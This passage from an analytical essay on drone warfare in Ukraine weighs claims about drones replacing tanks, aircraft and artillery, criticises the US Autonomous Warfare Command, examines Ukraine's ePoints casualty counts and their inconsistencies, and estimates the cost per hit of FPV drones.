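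Calcara and colleagues argue that jammers and air defences can stop drones, that drones need costly supporting equipment and highly trained people, and that ground troops can hide from them. They were responding to enthusiasts' claims that drones slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, give poor countries a cheap air force, and let states fight without troops on the ground. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which enthusiasts had cited as proof of a revolution, and found that skilled personnel, electronic warfare and air defence still mattered a great deal. They advised governments to be cautious about calls for radical change in their armed forces.

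This evidence comes from large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly for many hours, so it applies only partly to the FPV drones that Schmidt has in mind. Large drones are meant to return, so a defender who can shoot them down has largely removed the threat. An FPV drone is more like a guided shell than an aircraft, because it destroys itself in its attack and its owner can accept heavy losses as long as enough others arrive.

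The argument about ground troops is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from Schmidt. In his May 2025 talk at the Milken Institute, he said that Russia had switched from attacking in waves to using small rifle teams, "which are much harder to detect". He also described Ukrainian soldiers spending four days at a time in tunnels. Spreading out and taking cover are the methods Biddle describes, and in both cases the soldiers stayed at the front.

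But the armies of the First World War eventually used these methods to advance. In Ukraine the methods have done more to keep soldiers alive than to help them advance. By Schmidt's figure, Russia took less than 1% of the country in 2025. The armies there may still find a way to advance, since the Western Front also barely moved for more than three years, and FPV drones have played a large part in Ukraine only since 2023. If they don't, the sceptics will have been right that infantry survives, but they will have underestimated how much war has changed.

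Some sceptical assessments are also dated. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (March 2024) that drones had not fundamentally altered the character of war and would not decide who won in Ukraine. Most of the drones in this war had not yet flown when she wrote, since by Bronk's figures Ukraine went on to make more than two million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to make 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025.

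*The drone revolution?*, a scholarly article, adopts Calcara and colleagues' division between proponents and sceptics but criticises it for leaving little room for views in between. Bronk and Schmidt both hold views that fall partly in between. Bronk wants NATO to use drones to help its aircraft and artillery, and Schmidt now expects soldiers to follow the robots.

### Why Ukraine relies on drones

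In an interview quoted in RUSI's *Why Drones Can't Replace Traditional Firepower* (2025), Bronk said that Ukraine had grown more dependent on drones out of necessity, not "by choice". In the first two years of the full-scale war, Ukraine inflicted devastating defeats on Russia with massed artillery, guided anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry. It then ran short of soldiers, ammunition and equipment, and used drones to make up for the shortages.

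He adds that many Ukrainian commanders still prize the older weapons when they can get them. An anti-tank missile, or a BONUS shell designed to destroy armoured vehicles, responds faster than an FPV drone and is more likely to knock out its target. Artillery is also better at stopping infantry massing for an attack. But FPV drones are available in huge numbers, and on a front that barely moves, a slower and less reliable weapon can still wear the enemy down.

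Small Wars Journal (2025) published a similar defence of artillery, citing its range, volume of fire, destructive power and ability to work in any weather. Schmidt agrees that weather matters, and told his Milken audience that drones do best when the cloud is high.

He also agrees that Ukraine's drones are partly a substitute for aircraft, saying that Ukraine started the war with no air force and no navy and "essentially replaced the lack of an Air Force by drones". He exaggerates, because Ukraine did have an air force, though a much smaller one than Russia's. But if Ukraine used drones in place of aircraft it lacked, a country that has the aircraft may need fewer drones.

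Shortages of aircraft and artillery can't fully explain the drone war. Russia has more aircraft than Ukraine and plenty of artillery, yet Bronk reports that it uses even more drones than Ukraine does. Drones must therefore also be worth having for an army with other options. However, Russia combines them with artillery, electronic warfare and glide bombs (heavy winged bombs that an aircraft can release from a distance) rather than using them as a replacement.

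Bronk's best argument is that other weapons make drones more effective. Minefields restrict where Russian vehicles can go. Artillery, long-range missiles and bombs force Russian units to spread out, which makes it harder for them to protect themselves. Casualty counts record only the weapon that made the final hit, so they leave out this help. Bronk expects that if NATO bought drones instead of rebuilding its stocks of shells and missiles, Russia would counter them much more easily than it has in Ukraine.

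This is plausible, but nobody can measure it, because no army has fought this war with drones alone. Casualty counts can also understate their contribution, since drones find many of the targets that artillery then hits.

An army that relies on one kind of weapon also lets the enemy concentrate on countering it. Russia set up a specialist drone centre, Rubicon, in the summer of 2024. It has covered its vehicles with nets, bars, padding and short-range jammers, and it trains its infantry to shoot at drones. Its forces have also learned to locate Ukrainian drone crews and attack them with artillery, bombs and other drones. Bronk reports that casualties among the crews rose quickly in the spring and summer of 2025. Schmidt's answer is to change the drones faster than the enemy can adapt. Bronk would rather make Russia worry about several kinds of weapon at once, including the aircraft that it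 has had less reason to prepare for.

### Winning engagements and winning wars

In *The Drone and AI Delusion*, published in August 2025, the pseudonymous military blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2025) attacked a speech that Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American arms company Anduril, had given in Taiwan. The blogger accused technologists like Luckey of mistaking "tactical disruption for strategic transformation". A drone that destroys a vehicle wins a single engagement, but to win a war an army also needs training, supplies, enough people, a plan that connects its battles to a political aim, and a public willing to keep paying for the war.

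The essay also disputes the common complaint that the United States wastes money on a few superb weapons when it could buy many cheap ones. Only $172 billion, about a fifth of the 2024 defence budget, went on new equipment of any kind. The author thinks this is too little to replace old aircraft and ships, restock ammunition and invest seriously in drones. Start-ups appeal to politicians because they seem to offer a way to avoid choosing among these needs.

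This criticism applies more to Schmidt's view as the press reported it than to the one he gave Gardels, which was about systems rather than single weapons. His argument is weaker when he tries to show that an expensive weapon is obsolete, because he usually compares the price of one drone with the price of one target.

Bronk makes the same objection with evidence from the front. By mid-2025 Ukraine was among the best in the world at making and using drones, but it was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground. Its drones had prevented large Russian breakthroughs and inflicted enormous losses, yet Ukraine had not regained the initiative. Bronk doubts that a Western army could do better with fewer drones, slower factories, stricter peacetime rules and much less practice. Late deliveries in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme partly support his view.

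The comparison with Ukraine's earlier victories has limits, because the Russian army was smaller and worse prepared in 2022 than in 2025. The change in results may have little to do with the switch to drones, and Ukraine might have lost far more ground without them. After Bronk wrote, several observers in 2026 also described the war as turning in Ukraine's favor. Even so, drones mainly stop the other side from advancing, which is a poor basis for forecasting that machines will clear ground for people to take.

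### The $5,000 drone and the $5 million tank

Schmidt reasons from prices most clearly when he talks about tanks. At the Milken Institute he said, "Nobody uses tanks anymore," and called them "completely unsafe". He then repeated his comparison of a $5,000 drone with a $5 million tank, and said that the United States should give its stored Abrams tanks away.

He corrected the first claim a few sentences later, saying that armies in Ukraine still used tanks and armoured personnel carriers once every 12 hours. For about ten minutes between daylight and darkness, neither thermal nor ordinary cameras work well enough to guide a drone, so crews use that time to rush people into or out of the tunnels at the front.

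This use is very different from a tank leading an attack across open country, but it is regular, and a flying drone cannot do the same job. It is a stronger argument for keeping armoured vehicles in general than for keeping tanks, since a carrier with no large gun can also move people.

Schmidt described the cost comparison as a "kill ratio" of a thousand to one or higher, but it is a ratio of prices and changes with the prices chosen. Defense News (2025) used a $500 drone in the same comparison, which makes the ratio ten thousand to one. Schmidt mentioned in passing that American tanks cost $30 million. At that price, the ratio for his $5,000 drone is six thousand to one.

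None of these figures accounts for drones that miss. Bronk writes that usually only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets, and that fewer still do decisive damage. If, for illustration, one drone in ten got through and one in five of those destroyed the tank, the attacker would need an average of 50 drones, costing $250,000. The tank would then cost 20 times as much as the drones used to destroy it, instead of 1,000 times as much. At Schmidt's prices, an army would have to use 1,000 drones on each tank before the drones cost as much as the tank.

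Drones are therefore much cheaper even if most of them fail, so sceptics who point only to the failures haven't answered Schmidt. The full cost would also include pilots, reconnaissance drones and radio equipment, but these would have to be very expensive to make up the difference.

The better reply is that cheap ways to destroy a tank are not new. Bronk puts the price of an ordinary guided bomb, which can destroy an armoured vehicle, at $20,000 to $30,000. The tank in Schmidt's example costs about two hundred times as much, leaving out the cost of the aircraft that drops the bomb. Armies have had guided bombs for decades and have kept buying tanks because they want a heavy gun, protected by armour, that can move with the infantry. A tank becomes obsolete when it can no longer do that job or when something else does it better, and the price of the weapon that destroys it doesn't show whether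 either has happened.

Drones might still make the tank obsolete by stopping it before it reaches the fight. They have done this on much of the Ukrainian front, where they watch nearly all the ground a tank would have to cross. Bronk and Schmidt disagree about whether drones could also do this to an army with air superiority, meaning enough control of the sky to fly and bomb more or less freely.

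Governments near Russia are still buying tanks. In August 2025, three months after Schmidt's talk, Poland signed a contract worth about $6.5 billion for another 180 South Korean K2 tanks, along with support vehicles.

Britain has moved closer to Schmidt's position. According to Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, the British military adopted a "20-40-40" plan under which 20% of its forces would be heavy equipment such as tanks and artillery, 40% one-way drones, and 40% reusable uncrewed systems. The split is hard to interpret without knowing what the percentages measure. If they refer to the number of machines, Britain would buy 40 one-way drones for every 20 tanks. At Schmidt's prices, the tanks would cost $100 million and the drones $200,000.

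Schmidt is right that tanks can no longer lead daylight attacks over ground monitored by drones, at least in the war in Ukraine so far. But armies still use tanks, despite his claim that nobody does, and the low price of drones is no reason for an army to give its tanks away before it has something else that can do their work.

### Cheap drones beside expensive weapons

Many analysts therefore want armies to use drones alongside soldiers and heavy weapons. Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI, said in Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield* that drones play a critical role but are not the future on their own. He wants drones that work with an army's other equipment, and he questions whether inventors are concentrating on the right things.

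Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz are more impressed by drones. They wrote in Foreign Affairs in July 2025 that recent operations by Ukraine and Israel marked a turning point because they showed the growing power of cheap, AI-enabled systems against traditional weapons, according to CSET's *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025). CSET is the Georgetown University research centre where Kahn works.

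In Israel's campaign against Iran that summer, Israeli special forces used small drones, and Israel also used loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Bronk argues that these mattered because they opened the way for far more powerful fighter jets and large armed drones. Iran had hundreds of thousands of drones of its own, but they did not protect it from Israel's air force.

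His plan for NATO works similarly. Ground troops launch cheap decoys, jammers and one-way attack drones at Russia's air defences. The defenders must switch on their radars and use up their missiles, or let the drones through. While they are busy, NATO fires its expensive missiles at the radars and launchers. Once the defences are weak enough, jets can fly in with several guided bombs each. Ukraine has had significant success with the first part of this method, using drones to help American ATACMS missiles reach Russian S-400 air defence systems.

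Schmidt sees much less of a role for crewed jets, and told the Milken audience that a fighter with a human in it "makes absolutely no sense". But in the same talk he described one of Russia's most effective weapons, a glide bomb of 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms dropped by the Su-34, a jet with a crew of two. He said Ukrainians could watch the aircraft release the bomb but had no defence against it, though they were learning to attack the drones that helped direct it. An uncrewed aircraft might one day do the same job, but in 2025 a crewed jet was doing it well.

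Guided bombs are accurate and fairly cheap, and existing factories can make them in large numbers, so they come close to what Schmidt means by precision mass. But Bronk would deliver them by expensive jet, while Schmidt wants the whole system to be cheap. Bronk's plan also depends on the jets getting past Russia's air defences, which he admits will take urgent investment. If they couldn't, NATO would be in much the same position as Ukraine, but with fewer drones.

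An army that wants both kinds of weapon must still decide how much of each to buy. The $1.1 billion budget of the Drone Dominance programme is less than 1% of what the United States spent on new equipment in 2024 alone. An American general could multiply that budget several times and still have a force made up mostly of traditional weapons.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new military command for drones and other robotic weapons, and defended it by arguing for a mixed force. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes him comparing the existing high-end weapons to "bolts of lightning" and saying that the military also needed "steady wind and rain", meaning masses of drones and other autonomous systems cheap enough to lose. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that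 he also said Ukraine's lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that an army needs a system built to adapt. Schmidt had told Gardels much the same three months earlier.

The Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands run operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have some of the services' powers too, with its own people, budget, purchasing authority and career paths. A four-star officer would lead it, and the target date is 1 October 2027.

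Each service will also set up its own part of the new structure, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the Army created an autonomy command within two days of the speech.

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who was already running Drone Dominance, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They work through an office that Hegseth created in mid-2026 to bring together the military's drone programmes. Under the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, that office also oversees the counter-drone task force, which had awarded Schmidt's company its largest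 American contract.

Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in armour. The name is awkward for anyone who wants to argue from history, because France eventually won the Hundred Years' War, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Calcara and colleagues had already cited a 2019 US Army blog post titled "The Myth of Agincourt and Lessons on Army Modernization".

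West and Strasiser set out their timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November. They planned to send instructions to the forces and have the services set up careers in robotics by 4 December, discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of the year, and send President Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the command's mission has official approval. The mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which is Schmidt's argument.

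Hegseth launched a second effort, Project Meridian, on the same day, to identify the technologies that the United States will need to dominate future battlefields. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. They have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, to produce a public report with a classified annex, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). The memo that commissioned the project has four paragraphs. According to Turse, it lists artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy, robotics and biotechnology among the fields to cover, and contains little else.

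### Oversight, waste and conflicts of interest

Turse's article in The Intercept collects the main criticisms of both plans. An anonymous former Pentagon official told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially" from the new command. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors government spending, said the command's purpose was to avoid oversight by sending untested autonomous weapons into combat.

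Hegseth says his aim is speed. He wants soldiers and engineers to improve weapons together, close to the fighting, and he suggested testing them on the battlefield where possible. Schmidt admires Ukraine for working this way. But Ukraine took the risk of using half-tested weapons while fighting for its survival, and an American command could make the practice permanent in peacetime. A faulty drone would then reach soldiers, and perhaps civilians, before any independent tester had seen it.

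Congress is the most obvious check, since the command needs new legislation. The November memo weakens that check by providing that, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could not create the full command this way, but he could give West's team some of his existing powers. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst at CSIS, judged in *Reshaping Defense* (2026) that some of Hegseth's initiatives had support from both parties and others faced opposition, but that all of them faced a long process.

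Project Meridian has a plainer conflict of interest. Luckey's company sells autonomous weapons, Musk's sells rockets, satellites and AI, and both men will advise the military on which technologies it needs. Schmidt has the same conflict, but the Pentagon is free to ignore the forecasts he makes in interviews and articles. Outsiders will at least be able to compare the recommendations in the public part of the Meridian report with the directors' products, though not those in the classified annex.

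The closest thing to an official reply is an open letter that West and Strasiser published in October, though they did not address it to the critics. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes them as writing, "Urgency does not excuse imprecision." They promised to push money and purchasing decisions down to soldiers at the front, and to judge success by how quickly a problem in the field leads to a solution the military can mass-produce. This would not reassure the critics much, because a team that judges itself by speed has little reason to slow down for testing, and soldiers at the front are badly placed to notice that a contractor is overcharging.

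### Where the two sides disagree

Schmidt, Bronk and Hegseth all accept that armies need large numbers of drones and a system around them. How much else an army can give up depends on six questions.

| Question | Schmidt's answer | The opposing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the killing? | Drones do most of it, and their share will grow | Drones do most of it in Ukraine, with help from mines, artillery and bombs that casualty counts leave out |
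| At what cost? | One cheap drone can destroy a target worth a thousand times as much | The price should include the drones that miss, the crews and the supporting equipment |
| With how much autonomy? | Drones will finish attacks alone when jamming cuts the link | Drones still depend on skilled people and can still be stopped |
| Do soldiers leave the front? | Machines go in first and people last | Soldiers adapt, hide and stay, because only they can hold ground |
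| Who approves strikes? | People supervise and step in when something looks wrong, except with nuclear weapons, where they always decide | Those who want a ban say that a machine must never decide to kill |
| Is Ukraine typical? | Every serious army will have to fight this way | Ukraine fights this way largely because it lacks aircraft, shells and soldiers |

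## How much of the killing drones do in Ukraine

Schmidt told Gardels that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. In his Foreign Affairs article of August 2025, he had attributed 80% of Russian casualties and 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles to drones. The 96% is a share of the hits recorded in a Ukrainian reward scheme for drone units, and most estimates that cover all Russian casualties are lower. Drones' share of casualties may therefore not have risen as much in those seven months as the two figures suggest.

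### Where the 96% comes from

Schmidt's 96% figure comes from numbers released by Fedorov, the defence minister at the time. On 3 April he announced that Ukraine had verified on video 35,351 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in March "under the Army of Drones.Bonus program", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Army of Drones eliminates over 35,000 occupiers in March* (2026). The Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses* attributes 33,988 of these verified losses to drones, or 96%, and 1,363 to artillery. President Zelensky published the same numbers, using Fedorov's data. Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia's losses in March* (2026) then attributed 96% of "total casualties" to drones, as Schmidt did.

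The total is almost certainly incomplete. Ukrinform's *Zelensky* quotes the president attributing the 1,363 to "artillery and other strikes", while the ministry mentions only artillery. If Zelensky's wording is right, a complete count would mean that Ukraine's guns, mortars, mines, rifles and aircraft together killed or seriously wounded 44 Russians a day, on a front more than 1,000 kilometres long. More likely, most of the casualties they caused were never counted.

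This is because Army of Drones Bonus, usually called ePoints, was set up to reward units for what they destroy. The programme confirms strikes "carried out by units using UAVs", or drones, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry began awarding points to snipers and army aviation only recently, according to its *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment were supplied*. A Russian soldier who steps on a mine laid a month earlier probably doesn't appear in the programme's records.

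Journalists also seem to have misread the April figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russians that month. The ministry later put the number hit by drones in April at 33,961, so the higher figure was probably the programme's total, which includes artillery.

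Fedorov was not a neutral source for the 96% figure that Schmidt quotes. He had created ePoints in his previous job as digital minister, and in January he had set a public target of killing 50,000 Russians a month. His ministry was also working with Schmidt's company.

### How Ukraine confirms a hit

Every claimed strike needs at least two supporting videos. An FPV drone's camera films the approach and cuts out on impact, so a second drone usually has to film the result. The Inquirer describes two such videos from April. In the first, a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws up his hands and runs. In the second, he lies motionless while a surveillance drone zooms in on his face.

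Units submit the footage through Delta, the army's battlefield software. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes a 2025 visit to an unmarked Kyiv office block where analysts check footage of thousands of hits a day. They classify each one as "hit" or "destroyed" and award points, which the unit can spend in a government online shop on more drones, jammers or ground robots.

This check is fairly strict by the standards of wartime casualty claims, and it may undercount drone casualties. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the real toll was higher because his pilots count only losses verified in Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). A drone that flies into a dugout, for example, may kill people no camera records. The drones' share of casualties could still be overstated if cameras miss a larger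 proportion of the casualties from other weapons.

The reviewers also have to judge from video whether a man is seriously wounded. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish team of military analysts, told the Post that it was unclear whether some of the wounded eventually return to fight. The reviewers work with Brave1, the government agency that designed the competition. The Post could not verify the videos it saw.

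### How points can distort the count

A soldier called Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles already out of action to earn more points. Crews have a similar incentive to attack soldiers who are already wounded. According to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, a unit gets eight points for a wounded Russian and 12 for a dead one. If a shell wounds a man and a drone then kills him, he is counted as a drone casualty. If one drone crew wounds him and another finds him an hour later, the analysts must recognize him in both crews' videos or they will count him twice.

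The points also influence whom the crews attack. In 2025 the reward for killing an infantryman rose from two points to six, and it later reached 12. A destroyed tank earned 40 points, according to the BBC. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, said the reward changed because Russia had pulled its equipment back and was sending small groups of infantry instead. Some of the increase in deaths comes from crews choosing people over vehicles, so it does not by itself mean that the drones had improved.

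At the reported values, killing a Russian drone pilot earns Ukrainian forces 24 points, twice as many as killing an infantryman. Schmidt told Gardels that Ukrainians prize killing a pilot even more than destroying a tank, but destroying a tank earns 40. The current values are secret, so he may know of a later change.

Some evidence suggests that crews aren't inflating the casualty count on a large scale. Between January and June 2026, the ministry's monthly total of confirmed hits on all targets almost doubled, from 105,798 to 200,218, but its count of casualties caused by drones fell slightly, even though soldiers were a priority target. If crews were freely inventing or duplicating kills, the casualty count would probably have risen too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because infantry are harder to find in summer, when there is more foliage to hide them.

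### Two official counts that do not fit together

Ukraine's General Staff publishes its own estimate of Russian losses from all weapons. The monthly totals come from a Ukrainian news report, Вакаренко's *Генштаб заявив про рекордні втрати Росії у вересні 2026 року* (2026), and the ministry's count of casualties from drones comes from ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The last column of the table divides the drone count by the General Staff's total.

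| 2026 | Drone casualties (ministry) | All casualties (General Staff) | Drones as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 29,572 | 31,710 | 93% |
| February | 26,204 | 26,090 | 100% |
| March | 33,989 | 31,960 | 106% |
| April | 33,961 | 32,980 | 103% |
| May | 30,548 | 33,760 | 90% |
| June | 27,072 | 39,290 | 69% |
| July | 30,272 | 42,860 | 71% |
| August | 29,554 | 42,020 | 70% |
| September | 32,739 | 46,230 | 71% |

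The General Staff's number should always be larger than the ministry's. It covers every weapon, and it includes all "killed and wounded", according to Taradiuk (2026) in *Russia suffers over 300,000 military losses in Ukraine since start of 2026*. The ministry counts only the killed and seriously wounded. Yet from February to April the ministry counted more casualties from drones alone than the General Staff recorded for all weapons, so at least one of the counts must have been wrong.

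In *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, Rushton (2026) calculated from the September numbers that drones caused about 70% of Russian losses. That seems much more believable than 96%, but the same method gives 106% for March, which is impossible.

Taken literally, the table means that other weapons caused no casualties in April and more than 12,000 in June. The General Staff credited its rising totals to more accurate and effective strikes (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russian troop losses rose 46% since January, hit 2026 high in September*). But drones presumably carried out most of those strikes, and the drone count hardly changed. A change in how the General Staff estimates losses would explain the jump more easily, though there is no direct evidence of one. Drones' share of casualties over the nine months was 84%, but that figure deserves little weight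 because the two counts behind it are so inconsistent. The Carnegie Endowment had already complained of "methodological confusion" in estimates of Russian casualties.

### Estimates from outside the ministry

Most other estimates fall between 70% and 80%. A Latvian intelligence service gave that range in January 2026 for deaths and injuries on both sides (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026). Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official now at the Razumkov Center in Kyiv, gave the same range for Russian casualties in The Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?*. Ukrainian officials said that in 2025 drones destroyed 80% of the people, equipment and vehicles their forces targeted (Osborne, *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*). Artillery, aircraft and missiles accounted for the rest.

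The main exception is CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, published in July 2026, which puts the share at over 90%. It attributes this only to "some estimates" and may be repeating the March figure. CSIS estimates Russian casualties from all causes in 2026 at 30,000 to 34,000 a month. The ministry counted an average of about 30,200 casualties from drones a month from January to June, which would be between 89% and all of the CSIS total. But if CSIS used Ukrainian data for its total, this comparison does not independently confirm the share.

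Less information is available about Ukrainian military casualties from Russian drones. The Latvian range covers them, and Rushton writes that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides. But Russia combines its drones with artillery, rockets and glide bombs, as Watling describes in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), so drones could account for a smaller share of Ukrainian casualties than of Russian ones. Drones killed at least 1,376 civilians and wounded at least 10,089 in 2025, more than all other weapons combined, according to UNN's *2025 became the deadliest year for Ukrainians*.

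Medical records could in principle provide a check that does not depend on either army's footage. *Pattern of blast injuries. A Systematic Review* found only a few studies of wounds from current wars such as the one in Ukraine, with little detail so far on what had exploded or where the victim was. In one, Ukrainian soldiers mostly had injuries to the limbs, face, neck and head, which a drone, a shell or a mine could cause. Hospital records would also tend to miss many drone victims because, as Melnyk points out, drones make evacuation dangerous and sometimes impossible.

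| Source | Period | What the source measures | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian commanders, in BBC | 2025 | Russian deaths and injuries | About 70% |
| Schmidt | August 2025 | Russian casualties | 80% |
| Schmidt | August 2025 | Destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles | 90% |
| Ukrainian officials, in Osborne | 2025 | People, equipment and vehicles targeted by Ukraine | 80% |
| UNN | 2025 | Civilian casualties | Over half |
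| Latvian intelligence, in AzVision | January 2026 | Killed and injured on both sides | 70–80% |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | March 2026 | Russians killed or seriously wounded, as confirmed in ePoints | 96% |
| Melnyk, in The Kyiv Independent | May 2026 | Russian casualties | 70–80% |
| "Some estimates", in CSIS | July 2026 | Russian casualties | Over 90% |
| Rushton | September 2026 | Ministry's drone count against General Staff's total | About 70% |

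Several of these estimates come from Ukrainian officials or people close to them, and Russia does not publish comprehensive casualty data. The Latvian estimate is probably the most independent, but Latvia's intelligence service may also have relied on information from Ukraine.

Even so, the claim that drones cause most Russian casualties would hold even if the March count were far off. If cameras had recorded only one in ten of the Russians killed or seriously wounded by artillery and other weapons, those weapons would have caused 13,630 casualties instead of 1,363, and the drones' share would still be 71%. If a fifth of the drone casualties were also false or duplicates, it would be 67%. Drones would have caused less than half only if the programme had missed about 24 of every 25 casualties from other weapons. Early in the war, artillery caused about 80% of casualties, according to Euromaidan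 Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*, so Schmidt is right that the change has been enormous.

### Whether drones could do it alone

Drones might kill fewer people without artillery and mines. Bronk points out that casualty counts leave out the help drones get from other weapons. CSIS attributes the slow pace of both sides' attacks to minefields, fortifications and heavy shelling as well as drones.

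The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when Ukraine greatly expanded its use of drones to make up for shortages. Watling judges the expansion effective. It created a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukraine could systematically attack Russian forces. Drones can evidently do most of the killing with less help than armies used to think necessary.

Other weapons still contributed. Watling reports that while Russian troops were assembling to attack, Ukrainian forces routinely mined their expected routes. Like Bronk, he found that Ukraine's reliance on fewer kinds of weapon had simplified Russia's problem, and he adds that its shortage of soldiers had left gaps that small Russian groups could slip through. Some Ukrainian commanders were trying to rebuild an advantage across a wider range of weapons, which suggests that drones alone were not enough.

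### Who steers the drones

The casualty figures are weakest as evidence for autonomy, although officials and analysts often discuss casualties and autonomy together. CIA director John Ratcliffe attributed the short survival times of Russian soldiers at the front to the spread of "AI-powered drones", according to Defense News' *Russian troops survive just 20-30 minutes on Ukraine's front lines* (2026). CSIS contrasts drone attacks with "human-to-human engagements", but a drone attack usually involves a human pilot hunting a human soldier.

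The ministry's March figures group all drones together, whether a pilot steered them to the end or software took over for the final dive. Delta can detect targets automatically in drone video, so someone could call a strike AI-assisted even if a pilot flew the whole attack.

Most of the drones in the count almost certainly had pilots, because FPV drones are the most common kind at the front. Right after giving Gardels the 96% figure, Schmidt said that the drone operator was now the most valuable target on the battlefield. Killing operators would achieve much less if their drones could find and hit targets without them. The March count is therefore good evidence that cheap drones flown by skilled people are effective. It can't show how effective autonomous drones are unless the ministry publishes how many of the 33,988 casualties came from drones that finished the attack without a pilot.

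## What a cheap drone costs per target hit

Even if drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, other weapons might do the same damage for less money. The useful comparison is cost per hit, which for drones is the price of one drone divided by the chance that a launch succeeds. A $500 drone that succeeds half the time costs $1,000 per hit, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time costs $5,000.

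### FPV drones and the Hornet

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), by the former Slovak army officer Jakub Jajcay, gives statistics from his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In 43% of sorties, the drone reached the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31%. In about 10%, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed, and in at least 6% it crashed because of interference from other drones or from Ukraine's own jammers. Dead batteries, pilot error and other causes account for the remaining tenth, roughly. A sortie used about $500 of equipment, so each successful hit cost about $1,160.

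Jajcay also gives a lower success rate, 20 to 30%, which includes missions his team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming. This rate measures how often a commander who asks for a strike will get one. Using it to calculate the cost of a hit would give too high a figure, because a drone that isn't launched can be used later.

About a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off, and the crew often could not repair it. If all of these had been wasted, each drone that flew would have cost $667 and each hit about $1,550. The true costs are probably a little lower, since crews fixed some of the faulty drones and stripped others for parts.

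The pilot also needs a navigator. Usually a reconnaissance drone has to follow the target, and sometimes another drone has to relay the radio signal. Jajcay doesn't put a price on these, but at his success rate every extra $100 per sortie adds about $230 to the cost of a hit. Basic training takes five weeks, and a pilot may need months to become really good.

Newer figures are similar. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, reports that Ukrainian sources usually put FPV effectiveness at 20 to 50%, with large differences between units. Russian armoured vehicles fitted with screens and other protection are much harder to destroy. According to data that Ukrainian special operators showed the author, disabling one takes 10 to 15 FPV drones on average. At $500 each, those drones cost $5,000 to $7,500. The $5,000 in Schmidt's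 tank comparison is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of stopping such a vehicle, although it covers ten drones at that price.

Glavcom gives a price for the Hornet but no success rate, so its cost per hit is very uncertain. If it hit its targets as often as an FPV drone, each hit would cost between $20,000 and $55,000. But it might hit them much less often. According to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that when they send 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site, about 10 arrive.

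| Drone | Price | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | About $1,160 |
| FPV, usual Ukrainian range | $500 | 20–50% | $1,000–2,500 |
| FPV against a heavily protected vehicle | $500 | 7–10% | $5,000–7,500 |
| Hornet, if it matched FPV drones | $10,000–11,000 | 20–50% | $20,000–55,000 |
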